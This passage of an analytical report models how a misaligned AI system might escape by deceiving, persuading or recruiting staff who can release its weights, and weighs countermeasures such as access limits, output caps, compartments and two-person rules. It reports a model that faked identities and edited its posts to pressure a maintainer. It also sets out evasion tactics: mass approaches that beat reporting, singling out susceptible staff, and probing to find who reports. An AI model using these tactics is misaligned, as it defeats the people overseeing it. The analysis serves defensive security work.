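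In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It created several false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI stresses that the model did not escape, since the testers had given it internet access, and that it was trying to finish its assigned task. But it tried to get a person to approve something it couldn't approve itself, which a human-enabled escape would also require.

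The refusal is good news for the project but weak evidence about the compliance rate, p. A person would refuse 95% of the time if p were 5% and 70% of the time if it were 30%, so one refusal favours the lower rate by a factor of only about 1.4. It would take 59 independent refusals in a row to conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, that p is below 5%. The maintainer was also a harder target than a colleague would be, because reviewing code from strangers is part of the job and the accounts had no history with the project. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

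Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replayed the incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

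Eight models then went through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Three of Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% or fewer. The newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that they were in a safety test, so their lower rates may be partly due to that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because the model usually concluded that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

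According to its written reasoning, Mythos 5 failed to complete attacks in the replay mainly because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account, and seldom because of concern about harm. A human tester follows a script and gives up after a refusal or two. A system that stops only when it has nothing left to try would make more attempts on each person, so a compliance rate estimated from one attempt would be too low.

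### How well warned staff might resist

An AI company's staff would plausibly do better than the people in these experiments. Many of them know that models can deceive, and a recent warning can help a great deal, as it seemed to in the telephone test at the University of Twente. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of AI avatars, cites research in which people rarely noticed manipulative turns in a conversation but complied less after a well-timed warning. In the July incident, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

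However, the warning at Twente seemed to stop working within two weeks, and staff who use a model all day can't treat every answer as a possible attack. Hackenburg and colleagues note that research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Knowing that the adviser is an AI may therefore protect people much less than knowing that a particular request is suspicious.

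None of these trials tested trained staff who had been told that a model might manipulate them and who held permissions that mattered. The claim that such staff would resist relies on analogy as much as the claim that AI would overwhelm them. Staff seem most likely to resist requests that stand out, such as a transfer of weights, and least likely to resist requests for routine approval.

### Multipliers for each kind of help

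The table applies multipliers to the middle rates from the human evidence. The assumed rate for knowing help was 1 in 100,000 people with access per year. The even split of that rate between persuaded and recruited help is arbitrary.

| Kind of help | Human rate | Multiplier (middle value) | Adjusted middle rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting, routine message | 5% per attempt | 1 to 5 (3) | 15% | Measured for clicks; middle value is judgement |
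| Unwitting, live conversation | 30% per person | 0.5 to 2 (1.3) | about 40% | Measured for other requests; transfer is judgement |
| Persuaded | 1 in 200,000 per year | 1 to 300 (30) | about 1 in 6,700 | Judgement |
| Recruited | 1 in 200,000 per year | 1 to 100 (10) | 1 in 20,000 | Judgement |

For a routine message, the top of the multiplier's range comes from the 4.5-fold advantage of AI-written emails over spam. The bottom is 1 because AI did no better than a skilled human. The multiplier should not be applied to the 20% rate for the best phishing lures, because that rate already reflects a well-chosen story.

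The range for live conversation is lower because the human testers were already skilled. AI's advantage over skilled persuaders was 1.4 to 1.9 in changing opinions and 1.3 in getting quiz takers to accept wrong answers. The bottom of the range allows for staff who were recently warned.

The multipliers for knowing help are large mainly because an AI system could ask many more people than human recruiters do. If human recruiters approach one person in a thousand each year, as in the earlier illustration, a system that approached everyone would make a thousand times as many attempts. It would get fewer than a thousand times as many helpers, though, because recruiters pick the people most likely to agree. The range is higher for persuaded help than for recruited help because a system can appeal for sympathy without offering anything, whereas a bribe needs a believable payment. The low end of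 both ranges represents the case where asking makes no difference.

If each person's chance of unwittingly helping is 15% instead of 5%, the number of people needed for a 50% chance that at least one does so falls from 14 to five. The risk of someone knowingly helping changes more. With the middle multipliers, the combined rate for the two kinds of knowing help is 1 in 5,000 per person-year, which raises the chance that at least one of 500 people knowingly helps within five years from 2.5% to 39%. At the top of both ranges, that chance is over 99%. These figures all assume that the system keeps trying for the whole five years and that nobody stops it.

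## When people do not fail independently: shared causes, chosen targets and alarms

Somebody might well stop a system that spends years trying to get people to release it, since anyone it approaches can report it. The basic formula leaves this out. It also assumes that people are interchangeable, that they decide independently, and that the system doesn't choose whom to approach.

Correcting for shared causes, chosen targets and alarms can change the estimate more than halving or doubling the headcount does. Most of the figures below come from Lain and colleagues' analysis of phishing tests at a logistics and finance company, because the tests recorded clicks, dangerous actions and reports for the same 14,733 people. An AI system would probably trick people more often than those emails did, but the corrections work the same way at higher rates.

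### Some people are easier to fool

If people are drawn at random from a large workforce and the system asks each of them only once, the risk for a given number of people depends only on the average chance that a person helps. Suppose that one person in a hundred at a large company would certainly help and nobody else ever would. A manager who can't tell them apart gives 100 employees access. The chance that this group includes at least one helper is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The basic formula gives the same answer with p at 1%. The earlier example had a risk of 100% because it assumed that the group was sure to include exactly one helper.

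Eight attempts to persuade one person are less likely to succeed than one attempt on each of eight people, because some people would never agree however often they were asked.

Participants at the company clicked on 5.67% of the emails. If each of them had independently clicked on each of eight emails with that probability, 37.3% would have clicked at least once, but only 32.1% did. The same calculation predicts that 1,056 people would click at least twice, and 1,448 did.

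The *beta-binomial distribution* is a standard way to model this. It gives each person a fixed rate of their own and uses two numbers, a and b, to describe how those rates vary across the population. The average rate is a ÷ (a + b), and people are more alike when the sum a + b is larger. The chance that one person refuses m attempts in a row is:

P(refuses all m) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

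Each fraction is slightly closer to 1 than the one before, because every refusal makes it more likely that this person is hard to fool.

The model reproduces both the average click rate and the 32.1% when a is about 0.91 and b is about 15.09. These values were chosen without using the number of repeat clickers, so that number is a fair test of the model. The model predicts about 1,440 repeat clickers, and there were actually 1,448. The correlation between two attempts on the same person is 1/(a + b + 1) = 1/17, or about 0.06. Even this low correlation means that someone who clicked on one email has an 11% chance of clicking on another, compared with 5% for someone who didn't.

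Differences between people don't explain all of the five-percentage-point gap between the prediction and the actual result, because two thirds of the participants saw warnings. Applying the basic formula to each warning group separately and averaging gives 35.4%, so the warnings account for nearly two of those points.

Data from other workplaces suggest that the remaining differences are real. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 20% of people who had clicked on one email clicked on the next, compared with 9% of people who hadn't, which implies a correlation of about 0.11. They estimate that stable differences between people explain 85% to 90% of this persistence. Each person also seems to be more susceptible to some persuasion tactics than others. A click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by about 11 percentage points if the two emails used the same tactics,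 and by about 4 points if they used different ones. At UC San Diego Health, where employees received about seven and a half emails each, Ho and colleagues found that 56% clicked at least once, compared with the 64% that the basic formula predicts.

This correction is small when each person faces only a handful of attempts. If three people each receive eight emails, it lowers the chance that at least one of them clicks from 75% to 69%. The correction is larger if the manipulator is persistent. After 50 attempts on one person, the basic formula gives a 95% chance of success and the fitted model gives 74%. The 74% is an extrapolation, since nobody in the experiment received more than eight emails, but some people probably would hold out against almost any number.

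### One compliance rate that nobody knows

Suppose that p is the same for everyone on the list and is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. It might depend, for example, on whether the system has found a convincing story. For 50 people, the chance that at least one lets the system escape is about 5% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher rate, so the overall risk is about 52%. Putting the average rate of 5.05% into the basic formula gives 93%, which is too high because the formula treats each person's failure as independent.

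The chance that at least one of the 50 people complies is 4.9% if p is 0.1%, and 99.5% if p is 10%. The overall risk is the average of those two chances, 52%. Averaging p first overstates the risk because raising p adds almost nothing once success is nearly certain, so a very high p in some cases can't make up for a low p in others.

| People | Risk if p is 0.1% | Risk if p is 10% | Correct overall risk | Risk using the average p |
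|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 65% | 33% | 40% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 99.5% | 52% | 93% |
| 500 | 39% | over 99.9% | 70% | over 99.9% |

Beyond about 50 people, the risk hardly rises for a while, because the main remaining uncertainty is whether the story works at all. Doubling the list to 100 people raises the risk only from 52% to 55%.

The ten lures that Ho and colleagues tested are a real example. Their click rates ranged from 1.8% to 30.8%. If a manipulator picked one of the ten at random and sent it to ten people, the chance of at least one click would be 62%. Applying the lures' average click rate of 12.6% to each person independently would give 74%.

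The same caution applies to the range of 1% to 20% for routine messages. At the middle value of 5%, the risk with 14 people is about 50%. If p is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 20%, the risk with 14 people is 53%, whereas calculating it from the average of the three rates would give 72%.

When people share an unknown p, each refusal is also evidence that the others will refuse. If 20 people in the first example have refused, the chance that p is 10% falls from 50% to 11%, and the chance that the next person complies falls from 5.1% to 1.2%. A developer can also learn about p by testing its own staff. However, past refusals reduce the risk much less if a manipulator can drop a failing story and try another, because the new story can have a different p. Where a release requires two people, a shared cause raises the risk instead of lowering it, because the same story can fool both.

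### Picking the easiest target

Suppose the system will risk only one approach. If it picks a person at random, its chance of success is the average compliance rate, whether five people have access or 5,000. If it can tell who is easiest to fool, it will approach that person, and a larger group probably includes someone who is easier to fool.

Under the distribution fitted to the company's clicks, an email to a random person gets a click 5.7% of the time. An email to the most susceptible person would get one 16% of the time on a list of ten people, 25% on a list of 50 and 35% on a list of 500. The figures for the most susceptible person are somewhat too high, because they assume the attacker knows exactly who that is and treat the effect of the warnings as a difference between people.

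The difference is much larger for rare acts. Suppose one person in 500 would knowingly free an AI system if it asked. A request to one random person would succeed 0.2% of the time. A system that could recognise such people would succeed whenever at least one of them had access, and the chance of that is 63% if 500 random people have access. Asking all 500 would be just as likely to succeed, but the system would also have to approach people who might refuse or report it.

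Some evidence suggests that language models can recognise susceptible people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model to earn approval from simulated users. In one setting the users were therapy clients, a minority of whom rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often found nothing unusual.

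The model's task was easier than it would be with real people, because the minority's background descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But it learned to use those hints only because doing so earned approval. A developer checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss such behaviour, since 98% of the sample would look fine.

Newer models also exploit weaknesses that people mention. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, had 15 models act as customer assistants and secretly told them to steer each customer towards the option the model would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen models did so, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to push that option, although the basic instruction didn't mention either. In one case, an airline customer who said that money was extremely tight was choosing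 between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model cited the lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

Across the nine open-source models, the hidden goal raised the rate of such pressure by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it was no issue. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject got slightly less pressure than those who said they did. One of OpenAI's models, GPT-6.1-sol, hardly ever pushed the hidden goal. Jiang and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not whether anybody gave in. The goal came from the company running the assistant, so the experiment shows the models' ability to apply such pressure more than any inclination to do so.

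A manipulator may need only obvious clues to pick a target. At the companies that Tóth and colleagues studied, new employees made up less than 10% of staff during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of successful phishing. A newcomer was therefore at least three times as easy to fool as a colleague, and it is rarely a secret who has just joined. An AI system that works with staff every day would have far more information about them, including who approves its work without reading it.

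### The race between compliance and reporting

Suppose now that the system approaches people one at a time, and that the first report ends the attempt. Each person either complies, with probability p, and the system gets out; or reports the approach, with probability r, and the system fails; or does neither, with probability 1 − p − r, and the system moves on. To succeed with the third person, for example, the system needs two people who do neither and then one who complies, which has probability (1 − p − r)² × p. Adding up the corresponding probabilities for all n people gives a geometric series, whose sum is:

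P = p/(p + r) × [1 − (1 − p − r)^n]

The part in brackets approaches 1 as n grows, so the risk can never exceed p/(p + r), however many people have access. This ceiling is the share of responses ending the attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, in which the person complies.

At the logistics and finance company, p was 4.14% for dangerous actions and r was 9.36%. The ceiling is therefore 4.14 ÷ 13.5, or 31%.

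| People | Risk if nobody reports | Risk if the first report ends the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 19% | 16% |
| 10 | 34% | 23% |
| 20 | 57% | 29% |
| 50 | 88% | 31% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 31% |

With 50 people, reporting cuts the risk from 88% to 31%. Adding another 450 people barely changes the 31%, because among the first 50 the system has nearly always met someone who complies or someone who reports.

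The formula has no case for someone who both complies and reports, although about 6% of the people who fell for an email then reported it. Those reports come too late to prevent the act, but leaving them out of r raises the ceiling by only about half a percentage point.

Ceilings at other workplaces vary a great deal:

| Test | p | r | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics and finance company, dangerous actions | 4.1% | 9.4% | 31% |
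| US university, submitted passwords | 3.0% | 5.6% | 35% |
| US financial technology firm, clicks | 10.4% | 9.6% | 52% |
| IRS by phone, 2007 | 60% | 8% | 88% |

The university's figure is rough because its password rate covers only some of the campaigns. The timings that Rozema and Davis recorded at the financial technology firm allow a partial check of the formula. It predicts that a click will come before any report about 52% of the time, and one did for eight of the 17 email templates (47%). That is consistent with the formula, but 17 templates are too few to test it precisely. Where the report came first, it typically preceded the first click by only about half an hour, so a security team that took an hour to respond would often have acted too late to prevent that click.

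Because the ceiling on the risk depends on the ratio of p to r, a developer that already has a long list can lower the risk more by improving reporting than by removing people. Halving the list from 50 people to 25 lowers the risk from 30.6% to 29.9%, while doubling the reporting rate instead lowers it to 18%. If the security team acts on only half of the reports, r is effectively halved and the risk rises to 47%.

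A better manipulator also raises the ceiling. With the same r, the ceiling is 62% at the adjusted middle rate of 15% for a routine message from an AI system.

### How a manipulator can avoid the alarm

The 31% ceiling applies to a manipulator that waits for each person's answer before it approaches the next. An AI system does not need to wait. If it messages all 50 people at once and the security team cannot act on a report in time to stop anyone from complying, the risk goes back up to 88%. If it approaches people in groups and reports always come too late to protect others in the same group, the risk is 45% with groups of ten and 67% with groups of 25.

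In a mass approach to 50 people, the chance that at least one of them reports it is over 99%. A report could still allow the developer to stop the escape if it takes time to complete. A person can grant a permission in seconds, but copying a model's weights to an outside server may take hours.

A system could also avoid the people who report. Reporting is much more concentrated than clicking. Only 29% of participants at the logistics and finance company reported any email in 15 months, even counting real ones. If everyone had been equally likely to report each fake email, 54% would have reported at least one of the eight. A system that knew who the reporters were could leave them out and still have about 35 people to approach on a typical list of 50. If those people complied at the average rate, at least one would comply 77% of the time. To find out who reports, the system could start with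 odd but harmless requests and see which ones reach the security team.

Long friendships have a similar effect. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports interviews with 145 people who had worked inside romance-scam operations. The scammers asked about a target's age, job, family and investments in the first few conversations. Long before asking for money, they dropped people who seldom replied or kept expressing doubts, so the people most likely to report a suspicious request never received one.

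In an experiment by the same researchers, 46% of people complied when an AI partner recommended an app, though this figure is imprecise because only 22 people completed the experiment. If 46% of people comply and 5% report the request (an invented figure), the ceiling is 90%.

Reports also become rarer when a request looks innocent. In the 2007 IRS test that FCW covered, more than seven times as many employees complied as raised the alarm. A more innocent-looking request therefore raises p and lowers r, and both changes raise the ceiling. At the logistics and finance company, 17% of recipients reported the most suspicious-looking fake email and 6% reported the least suspicious-looking one. With p held at 4.14%, those rates give ceilings of 19% and 42%.

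Software could raise the alarm when people don't, though ordinary filters may not help much. Three widely used filters for harmful text flagged none of the romance-scam conversations, in which each message was friendly. Detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained to recognise exploitative replies did better, with 79% accuracy from the reply alone. They were less reliable for kinds of vulnerability that their training examples hadn't covered. The system can't befriend a monitor like this, but at 79% accuracy the monitor would raise many false alarms in a company where almost every conversation is innocent.

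### What extra people add

The effect of a longer list depends on how the system chooses its targets and on what happens after a report. The table shows the effect of doubling a list from 50 people to 100. The rows for a single approach use the fitted click rates, and the rows with reports use the rates for dangerous actions at the same company.

| How the attempt works | 50 people | 100 people |
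|---|---|---|
| System asks everyone once, nobody reports, p is 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| System asks everyone once, nobody reports, p is 4.14% | 88% | 99% |
| Same, but p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% | 52% | 55% |
| System approaches one random person | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| System approaches the most susceptible person | 25% | 28% |
| System asks one at a time until the first report | 31% | 31% |
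| Same, but the 50 extra people report 22% of approaches | 31% | 21% |

Giving more people access raises the risk most clearly when few of them would comply and nobody raises the alarm. This may be the case when the system needs someone to help it knowingly, especially if it can recognise the few who would agree. Adding people makes little difference when the system is already likely to succeed, when everyone's compliance depends on the same story, or when someone usually reports the attempt and ends it before it succeeds.

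Giving more people access can also lower the risk, as the last row shows. The 22% is the rate at which the company's heavy computer users reported fake emails. The calculation assumes that these users comply as often as everyone else and that the system approaches people in random order.

The formula for the race shows when one new person has this effect. Suppose the risk is P without the newcomer, and the system approaches the newcomer first. If the newcomer complies with probability p′ and reports with probability r′, the risk becomes p′ + (1 − p′ − r′) × P, which is lower than P whenever p′/(p′ + r′) is less than P.

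A newcomer who complies 4.14% of the time and reports 22% of the time complies in 16% of the cases where they do either. Adding them to the front of a list with a 31% risk lowers the risk to 27%. They would slightly raise the risk for a list of three typical people, which starts at 11%.

If the system can tell vigilant people from careless ones, it will approach a vigilant newcomer last or not at all. The newcomer will then protect nobody unless they can see the requests the system sends to other people.

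## Reducing how many people can act alone

Giving fewer people access, the usual way to protect something valuable, may barely lower the risk if many people still have access. Under the basic formula, at a compliance rate of 1%, going from 1,000 people to 500 lowers the risk only from 99.996% to 99.3%, while going from 20 to ten lowers it from 18% to 9.6%.

### How short a list would have to be

Rearranging the basic formula gives the longest list that keeps the risk at or below a chosen level R:

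n = ln(1 − R) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to a range of rates, including the middle estimates for an AI manipulator. It assumes that anyone on the list can release the system alone and that nobody reports the attempt.

| Kind of help | Risk with 100 people | Risk with 50 people | Longest list with a risk of 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting, live conversation (40%) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | nobody |
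| Unwitting, routine message from an AI (15%) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | nobody |
| Unwitting, routine message from a human (5%) | 99.4% | 92% | 2 people |
| Unwitting, a request that few fall for (1%) | 63% | 39% | 10 people |
| Knowing, 1 in 5,000 a year, over five years | 9.5% | 4.9% | 105 people |
| Knowing, 1 in 100,000 a year, over five years | 0.50% | 0.25% | about 2,100 people |

Halving the number of people with access roughly halves the risk that someone knowingly helps the system escape, and a developer could give 100 people access while keeping that risk below 10%. Limiting access may never be enough to prevent unwitting help, because even one person who can release the system by approving a routine-looking request creates a 15% risk. Reducing the number of people with access therefore won't help much until the developer makes sure that a deceived person can't release the system.

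A developer can also watch 20 people more closely than 1,000, which the formula doesn't account for. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. People at the lowest level get baseline background checks, repeated every 18 months. Those at the highest level, who look after the weights, also go through interviews, intensive monitoring and a new screening every 13 months. This should make people less likely to knowingly help an AI escape, though Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a state. But 20 people handling requests from several hundred researchers will be busy, which makes them easier to trick.

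### The argument over "the low tens"

The experts RAND interviewed about protecting model weights disagreed about how many people should have access to them. Some insisted that a developer can't secure its weights without sharply cutting the number, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Both sides could be right, one about deliberate help and the other about people being tricked. At the adjusted rate of 1 in 5,000 a year, the chance that someone knowingly helps within five years is 39% with 500 people and 2% with 20, so a cut to the low tens would be well worthwhile. But if each of those 20 could release the system by falling for one routine-looking message, the risk would still be 96%. RAND itself suggests that developers can avoid much of the trade-off by restricting what people with access can do.

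RAND's recommendations come in five security levels, according to the attackers that each should stop. At the second level, the whole relevant development team may have access to the weights. The third is the first level meant to stop a company's own employees, and it sets numerical limits:

- Up to 100 people may run any code they like on the weights, provided that a cap limits how much data comes out.
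- Up to 50 may work with the weights directly, on a network with no outside connections.
- Up to 20 may make copies.

Nobody has permanent access, and outside services have none. Even the 20 can't make a full copy alone, because copying requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. The limits are based on expert judgement, not a measured compliance rate. But they are tightest for the most dangerous permission, which a single limit on the number of people with "access" would not achieve.

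### What developers disclose

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how an employee gets access to weights, but does not give the number of employees who can. By then the company had introduced the two-person approval it had planned, with permission that expires automatically. It also reports that 5.2% of its staff worked on security or closely related tasks, which gives some indication of its effort but not of how many people could release a model.

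*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which analyses how an AI lab could lose control of a model, describes a lab with similar controls. The lab limits how much data can leave employees' devices and how long privileged sessions last. Its security is not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, who were also out of scope under Anthropic's 2025 policy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting weights against insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

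Without a published count, outsiders have to guess, as they did in the dispute over Anthropic's policy.

### Interfaces that never hand over the weights

For ordinary use of a model, RAND recommends an interface that accepts only text and returns only the model's output. Researchers who train the model further need more access, so RAND describes two extra functions that don't give them the weights. One runs an input through the model and returns the results of its final layer. The other takes gradients, which are numbers showing how those results should change, and works them back through the model to the input.

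Such functions need careful review. One that returned a single weight on request might look harmless, but an engineer could call it repeatedly to get all the weights.

A narrow interface is a strong defence against unwitting help. An engineer who runs a "routine backup" script through it can't send the weights anywhere, because the script never receives them. The interface also stops a user who wants to help the system or has taken a bribe. The people who could still let the system escape are those who can change the interface's code and those who administer the machines behind it. If an administrator gives the system a network connection from the inside, the interface can't prevent an escape, because the system is already running where its weights are stored.

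### Access that expires

When permissions expire after a few hours, fewer people have access at any given moment. Suppose 100 engineers can get access but only five have it on a typical afternoon. The system sends all 100 a deceptive request, and each has a 1% chance (p) of falling for it. If the request works only on someone who already has access, the risk that someone lets the system escape falls from 63% to 4.9%.

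That is the best case, because a system that works with these engineers may know when they have access, or may be able to give one of them a reason to request it. It could then wait and approach each of the 100 when they could help. Expiry would still force the deceived engineer to take an extra step and explain it to somebody, which gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong.

Making access expire does little to stop someone who knowingly helps the system escape. That person can request access like anyone else and give a false reason, so the relevant number is how many people can request access. Expiry is more useful for removing the extra permissions that, as Martin and Mercer noted, insiders tend to collect.

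### Keeping permission holders away from the system

A developer could also keep the people who can release the system from talking to it. The system would then have to get a colleague to pass on its request, and it would lose the manipulator's best tool, a live conversation in which it can answer doubts as they arise. Suppose three people can release the system. If it could talk to each of them, and each had a 40% chance of complying, the risk that at least one would release it would be 78%. If it could reach them only through a routine-looking message, and each had a 15% chance of complying, the risk would be 39%.

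The second figure is pessimistic because it is based on the assumption that some colleague always passes the message on. But treating a message from a trusted colleague as no more effective than one from the system is optimistic, since an engineer who sincerely believes a request is harmless may be more convincing than the system.

Separating custodians from the system works best against persuasion, because a custodian who never talks to the system won't spend months discussing its moral standing and is unlikely to grow attached to it. Separation doesn't stop bribes or threats that arrive through an outsider.

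Keeping the two groups apart is also getting harder, because AI systems now do much of the work that permission holders check. Anthropic tightened the review of code changes in its most sensitive repositories, but it also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that work isn't held up. Reviewers who never chat with a model may therefore still read its opinion of the code they are approving. In the lab described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards, and a model's access to internal resources can grow over time. The separation between the groups may therefore disappear without anyone deciding to end it.

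### Why compartments don't stop an escape

Organisations with many secrets often divide them into *compartments*, so that each group of staff sees only what its work requires. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, makes this the main principle for protecting a developer's research methods. It describes an imaginary researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data.

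Suppose a researcher needs information about another team's recipe. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the third of the study's five levels, someone cleared to see the recipe writes her a summary that leaves out the recipe itself, and software logs the transfer. At the fifth, the two teams work in separate buildings, she doesn't know who is on the other team, and the summary reaches her on a storage device under a two-person rule.

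Compartments protect research methods because the methods come in pieces. A spy in one compartment learns only that compartment's secrets and has to start again to get the next. But an escape requires only one full copy of a model's weights. For example, 100 people might be split into five compartments of 20, each with its own full copy that any member could release. If each person has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of a release is 18% in each compartment and 63% in at least one of the five, the same as for 100 people with no compartments.

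If each compartment instead held a fifth of the weights, and the system needed all five parts, the chance would fall to 0.02%, provided the compartments failed independently. But a model needs its weights together to run, so the people who look after the running copy could still release it. RAND also warns that, with some common designs, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

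Compartments reduce the risk when they keep copies of the weights away from people. A team that never receives the weights can't release them, whatever the system tells them. The number of copies therefore matters as much as the number of people. RAND notes that a single less secure copy can defeat the protection around all the others, and its third security level doesn't allow researchers to make extra copies for convenience.

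An AI system can also connect teams that a company keeps separate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with broad access to a company's code might reveal one team's secrets to another. A system that works for every team can also look in all of them for people who would help it escape.

### Limits on outgoing data

The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, while a page of text takes up a few kilobytes, so a developer can help protect the weights from theft by limiting how much data leaves the data centre. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

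RAND gives the example of a quota of one gigabyte a month, for at most 50 accounts, for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. Compressed weights still work well, so RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to about eight years.

The number of people matters here too, because their quotas add up. If all 50 researchers helped, they could copy out the full model in 20 months, or the compressed one in two months. Their combined quota is 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model, while RAND suggests, also as an example, limiting the total to 1% a year. A developer should therefore cap the total as well as each person's share.

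At its fourth level, RAND enforces the limit in hardware, for instance with cables that can carry only a limited amount of data. All connections together should let out no more than about 5% of the weights' size in a year. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years and a copy one-tenth the size would take two, which leaves time for somebody to notice.

Unlike the other measures, a physical limit on data transfer works whether an engineer is deceived, convinced or bribed, because the engineer can't send data faster than the cable allows. The only people who could still help the system escape are those who can replace the hardware or carry data around it. Thiergart and colleagues' draft requires any transfer too large for the cap to be made on encrypted storage devices, so whoever handles those devices becomes an obvious target.

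The limit relies on the model being much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say that developers will need other controls if it isn't. A company with many customers sends out a great deal of text, which may be why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

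Later work suggests two ways to reduce the conflict. Text compresses much better than weights, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests tighter limits for more capable models. The most capable would only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the protected area. Neither proposal shows that a large developer could work this way. In 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and expected them to tighten over time until stealing weights without detection would be very difficult.

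Hardware could eventually prevent almost everyone from reading the weights. In *confidential computing*, a protected part of the chip creates the key that unlocks the weights and never releases it, so no employee can leak it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that it could let developers make verifiable commitments about access. But Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips fall short, partly because their makers don't try to stop physical attacks. Even a perfect chip would run any code the developer had approved, so the people who approve that code could still let the system out.

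### The cost to safety research and outside scrutiny

The main objection to tight access is that it could slow AI safety research. Much of that research consists of probing the newest model, retraining it in different ways and looking for gaps in the monitoring around it. Researchers who must wait for approval before each experiment will run fewer of them. If they can't see other teams' results, they may also repeat work or miss a warning.

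Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, would suffer most. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for it fail the requirements of its third security level because they give researchers full access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would allow such research only inside the protected area. They would ban interactive coding there and require all code to be tested and digitally signed first. This would seriously burden exploratory work, in which a researcher may change a few lines of code dozens of times a day.

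Compartments also have drawbacks. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which strict compartments prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the constraints from the third level upwards. At the highest levels, staff could face travel limits, a ban on remote work and perhaps a requirement to live on site. The experts the team consulted mostly agreed that strong protection would be necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the expense for a particular organisation.

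One reply is that the most valuable restrictions hinder research the least. Almost no experiments require anyone to be able to send a full copy of the weights elsewhere. For interpretability research, RAND's isolated network is a workable compromise. Up to 50 people could run any code they liked in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. This would be less convenient, but they could still examine the whole model. Researchers could also develop their methods on less capable models outside the protected area, although what they learn may not apply to the newest model.

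These replies are less convincing for outside scrutiny. Independent testers can question a model through a narrow interface, as customers do, without increasing the number of people who can copy it. But RAND's fourth level bars third parties from the weights and the protected machines, which would prevent outsiders from examining the model's internals themselves. They could send code for the developer's staff to run, but they would then have to trust the company they were checking. A developer that wants credible outside review may have to let a few more people into the isolated room.

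Restricting access could also reduce reporting, because fewer people would see the system's suspicious requests. Reporting can lower the risk more than reducing the number of people with access does. But people don't need permission to release anything to report a request, so adding people who can only watch and object means more people could stop an escape, without adding anyone who could help the system escape. At its fourth security level, RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that more people can see the change and block it.

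## Requiring more than one person

A delay before a change takes effect gives colleagues a chance to block it. A *two-person rule* is stricter, because nothing happens until a second person agrees. Some bank vaults open only with two keys held by different people, and armed forces apply the same idea to nuclear weapons. More generally, a *quorum*, or k-of-n rule, lets any k of the n eligible people act together.

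### How the risk depends on the quorum

Suppose that each of n people independently complies with probability p. The chance that exactly j of them comply is C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. The system gets out if k or more people comply, so the risk is the sum of these chances:

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), for j = k to n

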